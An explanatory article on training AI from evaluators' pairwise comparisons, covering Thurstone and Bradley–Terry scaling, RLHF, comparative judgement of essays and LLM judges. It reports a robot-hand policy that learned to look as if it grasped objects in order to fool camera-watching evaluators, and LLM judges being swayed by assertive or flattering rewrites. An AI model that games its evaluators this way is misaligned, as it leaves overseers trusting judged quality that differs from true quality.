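# Training AI with evaluators who can only judge which of two outputs is better

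## What it means to judge only by comparison

Many AI systems learn from evaluators who compare two outputs and report which is better. Training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The method suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write down a formula for it.

An editor may be able to say which of two summaries is better without being able to grade either one. Suppose a language model has written two one-page summaries of the same study of battery materials. One opens with the main finding and gives the sample size, while the other doesn't reach the finding until its fourth paragraph. The editor prefers the first within a minute, but is stuck when a colleague asks for a mark out of 100. A mark of 100 could mean the best summary a specialist could write or the best this model has managed so far, and a summary that gets 70 today might get a different mark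 next week, after the editor has read thirty more.

The editor's verdict is a comparison, or relative judgement, which identifies the better of two candidates without grading either. A score, or absolute judgement, grades one candidate on a fixed scale, regardless of the alternatives. The evaluator is the person or model whose judgements steer training.

The evaluator's comparisons track judged quality, which can differ from true quality. True quality is what the people responsible for the system would want if they saw everything that matters. Suppose the well-organised summary overstates how long the batteries last, and the editor has not read the study. The editor still confidently picks that summary, and training pushes the model toward the worse of the two.

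### From verdicts to a scale

Psychologists studied comparisons long before computer scientists did. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone showed how to derive measurements from comparisons of things such as handwriting specimens, children's drawings and lifted weights. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always choose the same one. He proposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of its excellence, which varies between occasions around a most common value. The person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

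Write $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the two most common impressions, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for how widely the impressions spread, and $r$ for the correlation between their fluctuations within a single judgement. Thurstone's law is then

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ comes from the share of judgements that favour specimen 1. It is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. Thurstone described five cases of the law, and the simplest, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation. With the common spread as the unit of measurement, the law shrinks to

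$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$$

If the evaluator favours specimen 1 in 76% of judgements, then $x_{12}$ is about 0.71 and the specimens lie about one unit apart. The distance comes entirely from the evaluator's inconsistency. If the evaluator had picked specimen 1 every time, the formula would give no finite distance.

Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test. The scale also has no natural zero, so the researcher chooses one specimen as the zero point.

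AI researchers mostly use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history by Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

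With $\lambda_i = \log \pi_i$ as the item's quality, the same formula reads

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}$$

If the editor's preferred summary has a quality of 1 and the other has a quality of 0, the preferred summary wins 73% of comparisons. The win rate is 88% with a gap of 2, 95% with a gap of 3, and 50% with no gap. Adding 100 to both qualities leaves the gap at 1, so the win rate stays at 73% and the evaluator's verdicts look the same. Comparisons have no zero point, so two superb summaries can produce the same data as two dreadful ones.

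The model also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply across comparisons, which need not hold for real evaluators. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. If A beats B and B beats C at those odds, then under the model A must beat C at about 7.4 to 1.

Thurstone's Case V differs from Bradley–Terry only in using a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, class both as "smooth" comparisons, meaning that an evaluator is close to guessing when two candidates are nearly equal and becomes more reliable as the gap widens. They contrast this with a more convenient assumption, common in optimisation theory, that the evaluator is right with at least some fixed probability however close the candidates are. The smooth version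 seems much more realistic for an editor comparing two decent summaries.

### Christiano's argument for comparing

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, on the wiki Arbital. He imagined having to rate an action with a number between 0 and 1, and found that this "feels really hard". His intuitive rating depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done, and he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was. It felt much easier to supply a function $C(a, a')$ that is positive when $a$ is the better action and negative when $a'$ is. A function that returned only +1 or −1 would be enough for most purposes he had in mind.

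His second point is that training can use scores only if they are both sensitive and extremely consistent. The rater must be sensitive enough to give clearly different scores to any two options that differ in an important way, since otherwise the system has no incentive to make small improvements. The scores must be consistent because training compares a score given on Monday with one given on Friday. The finer the distinctions a rater tries to make, the more a change in mood or standards will distort them. Even a rater who is sensitive, and consistent on average, adds noise to each score.

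Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor's marks out of 100 have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, and that two summaries differ by 1 point in judged quality. If the editor marks them on separate days, so that the errors are independent, Thurstone's general law gives the difference between the marks a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the better summary gets the higher mark only 56% of the time. When the editor marks them side by side, a generous mood raises both marks. If that makes the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.2 points and the better summary gets the higher mark 67% of the time.

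All of this depends on the correlation being 0.9. Thurstone described the generous mood, but also an opposite effect, contrast, in which a good specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Contrast lowers the correlation and can make it negative. He thought the effect was slight for handwriting, at least compared with lifted weights. So the advantage of comparing depends on how an evaluator's errors are correlated. That has to be measured by experiment, and Christiano's sense that comparing is easier is a good reason to do so.

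Christiano considered two other solutions. An evaluator with unlimited time could list the system's possible actions, work out what it was capable of, and score each action against that, but no real evaluator has the time. Alternatively, a critic could propose an alternative to each action, and the evaluator could adjust the rating according to how good the alternative was, which is already nearly a comparison.

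He also explained how to train on comparisons directly. One method draws two outputs from the current model and adjusts the model so that the first does better against the second. In evolutionary search, a candidate's fitness is its average result against the rest of the population. For cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, he proposed treating the comparison as a two-player game. He considered the most important use of comparisons to be training one model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using its predictions to train another. He expected this to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

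### How comparisons became a training signal

Christiano was also first author of the experiment that carried this out with modern neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to reward step by step. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari game players without showing them any reward at all, and even blacked out the score on the Atari screen. Three processes ran at the same time:

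1. Collect pairs. The policy, which is the model being trained, seen as a rule for producing outputs, acts in the simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers that they can't tell. The researchers threw out the "can't tell" pairs.
2. Fit a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict the evaluator's judgements. It assigns a number to each moment of a clip. The sum over the clip plays the part of quality in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the network until its predicted win rates fit the person's choices as closely as possible.
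3. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's numbers as the reward.

The improved policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new clips for the person to compare, and the cycle repeats. This is the basic procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of language models adopted it for text, and Chen and colleagues note that language models can now make the comparisons too, at a much lower cost than people.

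The 2017 method made two practical adjustments when it applied the Bradley–Terry model. The model predicts that mistakes all but disappear as the gap between two rewards grows, but people misclick at some steady rate even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random. They also shifted the reward model's outputs to an average of zero, since comparisons don't determine that average and adding 100 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

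Most of the evaluators were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. They had a short guide for each task explaining what counted as better. For one of the robots, moving to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. Evaluators took three to five seconds on average to answer.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as those of a flawless synthetic evaluator to equally efficient, and on one task they were better. The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, with more mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained policy beat the standard method because people gave credit for any progress toward passing a car. In Qbert, the human-trained policy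 never got past the first level. The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a behaviour that had no existing reward function. Training it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' own time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the flip that reward produced as "a lot less elegant".

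In running their experiments, Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, so they chose comparisons, though they did not quantify the difference. They separately tested both kinds of feedback using a synthetic evaluator that knew the reward perfectly and either compared clips or gave each clip's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that a network has trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. These results help show what neural networks learn easily, but they have no bearing on the editor's difficulty in deciding what a 70 means, because the synthetic evaluator already knew the exact reward.

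The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points and never tried to score, so the same volley went on and on.

### Three separate questions

There are three separate questions in asking whether comparisons are enough to train an AI system to behave well, and a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

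Christiano's argument is about how judging feels, and the 2017 paper's remark is about consistency. Neither shows that the comparisons are correct, because an evaluator could find comparing easy, give the same answer every time, and still be wrong.

Optimisation theorists study whether training on comparisons converges by using a comparison oracle, a source that reports only which of two points has the better value, possibly with errors. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) proves that comparisons alone are enough to solve a class of smooth, bowl-shaped problems at close to the best possible speed.

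A convergence proof covers only quality as the evaluators judge it, which may differ from actual quality. OpenAI described a robot hand being trained to grasp objects while evaluators watched through a camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators honestly reported which clip looked better. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

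The appendix of the 2017 paper has a less dramatic example. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty from the reward because nobody can see torque in a video clip. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but large torques would still strain a physical robot's motors, and comparing more such clips would not reduce the torques unless they happened to change something visible.

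## Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent than scores but did not quantify the difference. Three years earlier, Shah, Parekh and colleagues at Berkeley had done so in an experiment, reported in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A hundred people did each task, each randomly assigned to answer by scoring or by comparing.

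Both groups worked on the same questions, all of which had numerical answers. In one task, the scoring group estimated the distance between the cities in each of sixteen American pairs. The comparing group saw two pairs at a time and picked the pair with the larger distance. In the other tasks, people judged how much of a box a circle filled, counted misspelled words, guessed ages from photographs, estimated the frequency of piano notes, and rated product taglines and image search results.

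To compare the groups, the researchers converted the scores into choices. If someone estimated one distance at 900 miles and the next at 700, that counted as picking the first, and equal scores counted as half an error. For five tasks, they could check the choices against the correct answers. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their error rate is the share of answers that disagreed with each other.

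| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

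Comparing led to fewer errors and took less time than scoring on every task, though the margins varied greatly. People who scored the city distances put them in the wrong order 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who compared them were wrong 17% of the time and finished in 84 seconds instead of 305. Both groups did badly on misspelled words, where comparing lowered the error rate by only six points. With about fifty people in each group, the two-point gap for taglines could easily be due to chance.

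### Why scores turned into rankings did worse

This result looks odd from the standpoint of information theory. A comparison can be worked out from two scores, so the scores seem to contain everything the comparison does and more. Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of the field, processing data can't add information. Asking for scores and ranking them afterwards therefore seems to be at least as good as asking for comparisons.

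Shah and colleagues answer that this would hold only if people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads and checking which score was higher. The error rates suggest that people don't, and that comparing is a separate mental act with its own, smaller errors.

Differences between generous and harsh raters, a common complaint about scores, can't explain these results, because the researchers ranked each person's scores only against that person's other scores. Someone who overestimated every distance by a third would still have put them all in the right order. The errors must come from inconsistency in each person's scores from question to question. Ties probably account for some of the errors too, since answering "1,000 miles" twice counts as half an error, whereas the people comparing had to choose.

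### When lower noise makes up for less information

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can provide several, so scoring can be the better method even if evaluators make fewer errors when comparing. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for the lost information.

Suppose there are $d$ items and the researcher can afford $n$ answers. Each score equals the item's quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Each comparison follows Thurstone's Case V, with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma_o$ on the difference between the two qualities. The theorem concerns the minimax risk, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case it could face. If the researcher spreads the scores evenly over the items, the risk per item is

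$$\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

If the researcher spreads comparisons evenly over all the pairs, and $n$ is large enough, the risk per item lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $x$, and $B$ is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average.

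Every expression contains the factor $d/n$, so doubling the number of answers halves the risk for scores and both bounds for comparisons. Collecting more answers therefore doesn't favour either method, and neither does adding items to the list. The choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended this to a broad class of models that includes Bradley–Terry, and proved that the errors from scoring and comparing shrink at the same rate, apart from constant factors.

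Those constants leave many cases undecided. The value of $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4, which it approaches when the items are close together relative to the noise. Even then, the bounds guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if $\sigma_c$ is more than about nine times $\sigma_o$, and for scores only if $\sigma_o$ is more than about seventy times $\sigma_c$. An editor whose separate marks have errors of 5 points and whose side-by-side judgements have errors of about 2.2 falls well inside the undecided range.

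As the items spread further apart, $\kappa$ shrinks and the guarantee weakens further. Similarly, Thurstone's law gives no finite distance between two specimens if an evaluator always picks the same one.

In practice, the theorem is a reason to collect a few comparisons and a few scores on items whose true values are already known, and measure the noise in each, before choosing a method.

For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers. They drew five scorers and five comparers at random, fitted a model suited to each type of answer, and repeated this 100 times. Before measuring the error, they rescaled each set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, which assumes the user already knows the ends of the scale. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 from comparisons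 and 0.508 from scores. For misspelled words, scores had the lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but this gap was far smaller than the variation between draws.

Comparisons produced a better ordering than scores on all three tasks. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an unrelated one. For city distances, tau was 0.547 from comparisons and 0.085 from scores.

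Accuracy also depends on which pairs the evaluators compare. The bound on the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items when comparisons are spread over all the pairs, but with the cube when the items form two halves linked by only one pair.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Education researchers have tried comparisons on a much larger scale, with students' work. In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners see two essays at a time and pick the better one, without giving marks or having to explain their choice. For *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) told their judges that a gut reaction was fine and that they should not re-mark the essays. A computer then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts, which places every essay on one scale.

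Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, began promoting the method in the 1990s. He argued mainly that when a judge compares two performances, "the judge's standard cancels out", so a lenient judge and a strict judge can still pick the same one.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how a team at Goldsmiths in London put this into practice. In a first trial, six researchers each made 40 comparisons among twenty design portfolios of known quality, and their ranking correlated with the known one at 0.89. The judges shared paper portfolios and had to wait for ones that others were using. The team then moved the work online. In the next large trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios.

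Comparing every possible pair of portfolios would have taken more than 60,000 judgments. The judges made 3,416, because the software used earlier verdicts to decide which portfolios to show together. The first four rounds worked like a Swiss chess tournament, in which winners meet winners and losers meet losers. After that, the software looked for pairs in which one portfolio was about twice as likely to win as the other, based on their estimated quality.

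If one output wins with probability $p$, the information in the verdict is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is highest for an even match and approaches zero as the result becomes certain. Odds of two to one are a compromise that keeps about 90% of the maximum and spares the judges the hardest comparisons.

The reported reliabilities were very high. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 23 teachers and examiners judging 564 geography essays. Advocates repeatedly claimed that the method was more reliable than conventional marking.

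### The dispute over adaptive pairing

The usual measure of reliability in this field is scale separation reliability,

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

where $SD^2$ is the variance of the essays' estimated scores and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. It estimates how much of the spread among the scores is real. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the squared standard errors average 0.8, the reliability is 0.8.

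*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) simulated adaptive sessions and found that this statistic could exceed 0.8 on random data. If judges toss a coin for every pair, some essays still win all four opening rounds by luck, and the software then matches them with other lucky essays. Each then wins about half its contests, but its estimate stays high because the model already rates its opponents highly. With random pairing, the same essays would win half their contests against opponents of every standing, and their estimates would fall back toward the middle. Adaptive pairing preserves the early luck and spreads the estimates out, which increases the variance in the formula and makes the reliability look excellent.

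*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) then looked for the same inflation with real examiners. The study used 150 essays, averaging about 500 words, from an English exam for 16-year-olds. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, one group of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs and a separate group judged random pairs.

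The adaptive session had a reported reliability of 0.97. For a subset of the essays, the researchers also collected comparisons of every possible pair, which let them measure how far the scale had stretched. Correcting for this lowered the reliability to 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the session with random pairs. In the final analysis, these figures were 0.84 and 0.72. The adaptive session was still more reliable after the correction, but the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the Principal Examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one.

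Kimbell reports that the company running the software accepted that the problem was real, changed the algorithm and published the fix in 2018. In *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, RM Compare, which sells one version of the tool, credits Bramley's critique with making it stronger and tells users that the results are now "genuinely reliable", though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) report in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that many researchers have avoided adaptive pairing since Bramley's work.

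### How many comparisons are enough

Kinnear and colleagues collected the raw verdicts from 101 judging sessions in 41 papers and recalculated the reliability of each session. About three quarters of the sessions were on education. They used both scale separation reliability and split-halves reliability, which is easier to interpret. For split halves, they divided the judges at random into two groups, fitted a scale to each group's verdicts and correlated the two scales. The median was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. Split-halves reliability tends to be an underestimate because each scale is fitted to only half the data.

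Adaptive sessions again appeared more reliable than they were. Their scale separation reliability averaged 0.92, against 0.85 for non-adaptive sessions in the same range of comparisons per item. The researchers therefore based their advice on the 64 sessions they knew to be non-adaptive. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about twenty.

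They also recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. When one half of the judges reached 0.8, the scales from the two halves correlated above 0.7 in 32 of 35 sessions.

*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) recommends more data, with each item appearing in 41 comparisons. The recommendation is based on simulations in which the items' true qualities were known, and the paper notes that the figure depends on the true variance and the number of items.

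Extra comparisons can't remove real differences of taste. In three sessions where ordinary consumers tasted coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons. In another session, nine novice judges produced a scale separation reliability of 0.76 but a split-halves reliability of only 0.26. A researcher who looked only at the first number might have thought the scale nearly acceptable, but another small group of novices would probably have produced quite a different scale.

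None of these reliability figures shows that comparing essays is more reliable than marking them. In England, one examiner typically marks each exam essay, while a comparative session combines judgements from many people. Combining judgements tends to improve any method when the judges' errors are partly independent. Walland and Benton therefore tested comparison against other ways of combining several examiners' judgements, including a simplified scheme in which examiners assign each essay a level but not an exact mark.

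It isn't clear that comparing saves time on essays either. Shah and colleagues' workers could compare two photographs at a glance, but an examiner has to read both essays, and each essay has to appear in many comparisons. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a full set of paired comparisons took much longer than marking. The researchers thought a reduced set could take about as long as marking and predict equally well.

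### When language models do the judging

Language models now do much of the judging of other models' outputs, and the evidence is mixed on whether they too are more reliable when comparing than when scoring.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway a model judge. The four judges were a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama and Qwen. Each judge first evaluated pairs of existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering, with instructions to change only the tone and leave even factual mistakes in place. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

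The rewrite reversed the judges' verdict in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. Model size made no consistent difference. The larger Llama model reversed its comparisons more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model did so less often.

A reversal on MT-Bench isn't necessarily a mistake, since the questions are open-ended and a more confident or polite answer might be better. So the researchers also built a test with a checkable answer, using 400 prompts with three formatting rules each, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only whether a response obeyed the rules. When two responses obeyed all three and differed only in style, the right verdict was a tie. Judges scoring the responses separately gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of these cases, while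 those comparing them declared a tie in 2% to 7%, although the instructions allowed ties.

The scores could still tell good responses from bad ones, so they weren't stable under distraction merely because the judge gave everything the same score. The researchers paired a response that obeyed all the rules with one that broke some of them but sounded assertive. The accuracy of comparisons dropped sharply, especially when the worse response broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

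They also showed how someone could exploit the weakness. They made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive and had the judges evaluate them again. The models climbed considerably in the ranking based on comparisons but moved less in the one based on scores.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, July 2026) provides evidence in favour of comparing. Two model judges, Gemma and Qwen, assessed the stance of six replies to each of 300 situations. Stance meant how comforting or challenging the advice was, and how far it supported the person's own choices and a realistic view of the situation. The judges scored each reply separately in one version, and in the other they judged how its stance differed from that of a human-written reply.

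The two judges agreed on which of two replies was the closer match in 74.6% of cases when they scored each reply separately, and in 87.7% when they compared the replies. The correlation between their preferences rose from 0.36 to 0.71. The researchers estimated that reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about seven judgements per reply with separate scores, and fewer than two with comparisons. Comparisons also matched human rankings better, with an accuracy of 0.73 against 0.63 to 0.69.

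In these comparisons, the judges rated the size of each difference on a scale from −2 to 2, which gave more information than simply choosing one of the two replies. The benefit also concerned stance, whereas separate scores for the quality of the advice were already fairly consistent. The correlation between judges on quality was 0.59 for replies from the same model and 0.78 across models.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because comparing two candidates draws attention to whatever differs between them. Kumar and colleagues asked about stance, and the replies differed in stance. Two city distances likewise differ only in size. Tripathi and colleagues made pairs that were equal on the criterion but differed in tone, so tone was the only difference to notice.

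If this is right, comparing should help when candidates differ mainly in the quality the evaluator is supposed to judge, and hurt when they differ mainly in something else. Outputs from a single well-trained policy could easily be similar in substance and differ mainly in style.

### Order effects

A judge comparing two outputs has to see one of them first. A judge with position bias favours the output in a particular position, so swapping the order can change the verdict.

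Suppose A's quality is 1 higher than B's on the Bradley–Terry scale, so that an unbiased judge picks A 73% of the time. Now suppose the judge overrates whichever output comes first by 1. A wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Randomising the order turns this bias into extra noise and gives A an average win rate of 69%, which makes its lead look smaller than it is.

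A fixed order does more damage. If an experimenter always put the newer model's answer first, this judge would prefer the newer model 73% of the time even when the two models were equally good. Every round of training would then seem to improve the model.

Tripathi and colleagues told their judges to avoid position bias. They also ran every pair in both orders and combined the probabilities that the judge assigned to A, B and a tie. They left OpenAI's GPT models out of the experiment, partly because these models had pronounced position bias and partly because the researchers had no access to the probabilities needed to combine the two orders in the same way. Kumar and colleagues also averaged over both orders.

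In the example above, averaging the log-odds from the two orders recovers the true gap of 1 exactly, but this requires judging every pair twice. We can recover less if the judge only says which answer is better. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, the natural interpretation is a tie, and a judge who always picks the first answer provides no information.

### Agreement and correctness

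Much of this evidence measures agreement rather than correctness. Split-halves reliability measures how well one group of judges matches another. Kumar and colleagues describe their agreement figures as consistency checks between two models. Even the outside check on the adaptive essay scores used one senior examiner's marks, which are another opinion. Shah and colleagues have firmer evidence that comparisons can be more accurate, since five of their tasks had true answers, but those tasks were simple ones, such as judging the size of a circle.

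Averaging over many judges shrinks the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Suppose a judge's impression of an essay is the sum of the essay's true quality, a bonus for confident tone that every judge gives, and an error specific to that judge. Let these three parts be independent, with variances across essays of 1, 1 and 4. If 100 judges each give their impression of every essay and we split them into two groups of 50, the groups' averages correlate at 0.96. The average of all 100 correlates with true quality at only 0.70. Adding another thousand judges would raise the first correlation almost to 1 but the second only to 0.71.

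Comparing doesn't help with this kind of error. A judge's general leniency cancels out because it applies equally to both essays, but the bonus for confident tone goes to only one. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, rewriting an answer's tone swayed all four judges, which came from two families. Similarly, editors who haven't read the battery study all have the same gap in their knowledge, so they can agree on every pair and be wrong each time.

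## What comparisons cannot tell: how good, and how much better

Even if evaluators had no shared biases, knew everything relevant, and compared every pair of outputs any number of times, their verdicts wouldn't show how good any output was, and sometimes wouldn't show how much better one was than another.

### What a complete set of verdicts determines

Take three summaries, A, B and C, and assume the Bradley–Terry model holds. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 2, so A is 3 above C. The qualities could be 3, 2 and 0, or −47, −48 and −50, and no further comparison can decide between these. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general result: if any set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the comparisons exactly, it is unique up to an added constant. (A chain of comparisons must link all the items, or each separate group has its own constant.)

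Evaluators of language models normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a separate constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences within a prompt. A reward of 5 for a cooking answer and 2 for a legal answer therefore doesn't show that the cooking answer is better.

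As in Thurstone's law, the sizes of the gaps in quality are inferred from the evaluator's mistakes, so an evaluator who never makes mistakes reveals only the order. Chen and colleagues prove this with two functions, $f_1(z) = z$ and $f_2(z) = 2z$, which order every pair of points the same way but have different slopes at zero, so the slope cannot be estimated from error-free comparisons alone.

1. Both functions put any two points in the same order, so an error-free evaluator gives the same answers for both.
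2. The estimation method can choose which points to compare, but only from earlier answers and its own random choices. The questions, the answers and the final estimate $g$ therefore have the same distribution for both functions.
3. The true slopes are 1 and 2. For every $g$, $(g-1)^2 + (g-2)^2 \ge \tfrac12$, with equality at $g = 1.5$. The average squared error must therefore be at least 1/4 for one of the functions, however many comparisons the method uses.

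If an evaluator makes fewer errors as the gap in quality between two outputs widens, its error rate indicates the size of the gap, but only relative to the evaluator's own reliability. A win rate of 73% fits a gap of 1, or a gap of 2 judged by someone half as sensitive. Chen and colleagues prove that comparisons can't separate these cases unless the researcher already knows how the evaluator's error rate depends on the gap. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular form for this relationship.

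Without the sizes of the differences, we can't always tell whether a change to a model improves its answers on average. Suppose one change improves the answers to half the prompts by 3 and worsens the rest by 1, for an average gain of 1. Another change improves the same half by 1 and worsens the rest by 3, for an average loss of 1. An error-free evaluator would judge both changes the same way, as better on the first half and worse on the second. Using an equivalent example, Chen and colleagues show that any method of guessing whether the average rises or falls must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A Bradley–Terry evaluator's verdicts would distinguish the two changes, because it picks the better answer 95% of the time when the gap is 3 but only 73% of the time when the gap is 1.

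### Why training can often do without the constant

Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and add an arbitrary constant $c(x)$ for each prompt. The average reward of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) + c(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big]$$

The policy determines the answers but not the prompts, so the last term is the same for every policy and doesn't change which one is best.

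Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general test for this kind of ambiguity. Even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm could end up with any reward function that fits the data perfectly. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those functions lead to the same result in the application. When the application is finding the best policy in a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data pass this test, including comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors.

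When outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons of those outcomes may not be enough to determine which policy is better. Suppose an evaluator ranks outcome A above B and B above C, and a policy can either get B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. If A, B and C are worth 10, 4 and 0, the coin toss is better because it averages 5. If they are worth 10, 6 and 0, B is better. The ranking is the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons relies heavily on unlimited data and on errors that have exactly the assumed form.

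The constant can also do harm in reinforcement learning if it is added at every moment. Suppose people compare clips of equal length, and the reward model gives every moment an extra 1. Both clips gain the same amount, so the model fits the verdicts as well as before. But in a game that the policy can end early, longer games earn more, and the policy may learn to stall. Comparing clips of different lengths would help. Skalse and colleagues analysed data that include comparisons with an empty clip, whose reward is zero by definition.

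### Decisions that need a zero point

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen as well, which raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model drafts four answers:

- The combination is safe.
- It is safe, even at the maximum dose.
- It is safe with food.
- It is probably safe, but worth mentioning at the next doctor's appointment.

A pharmacist compares the drafts in pairs and prefers the last one in all three of its comparisons, but it still isn't good enough to show the patient.

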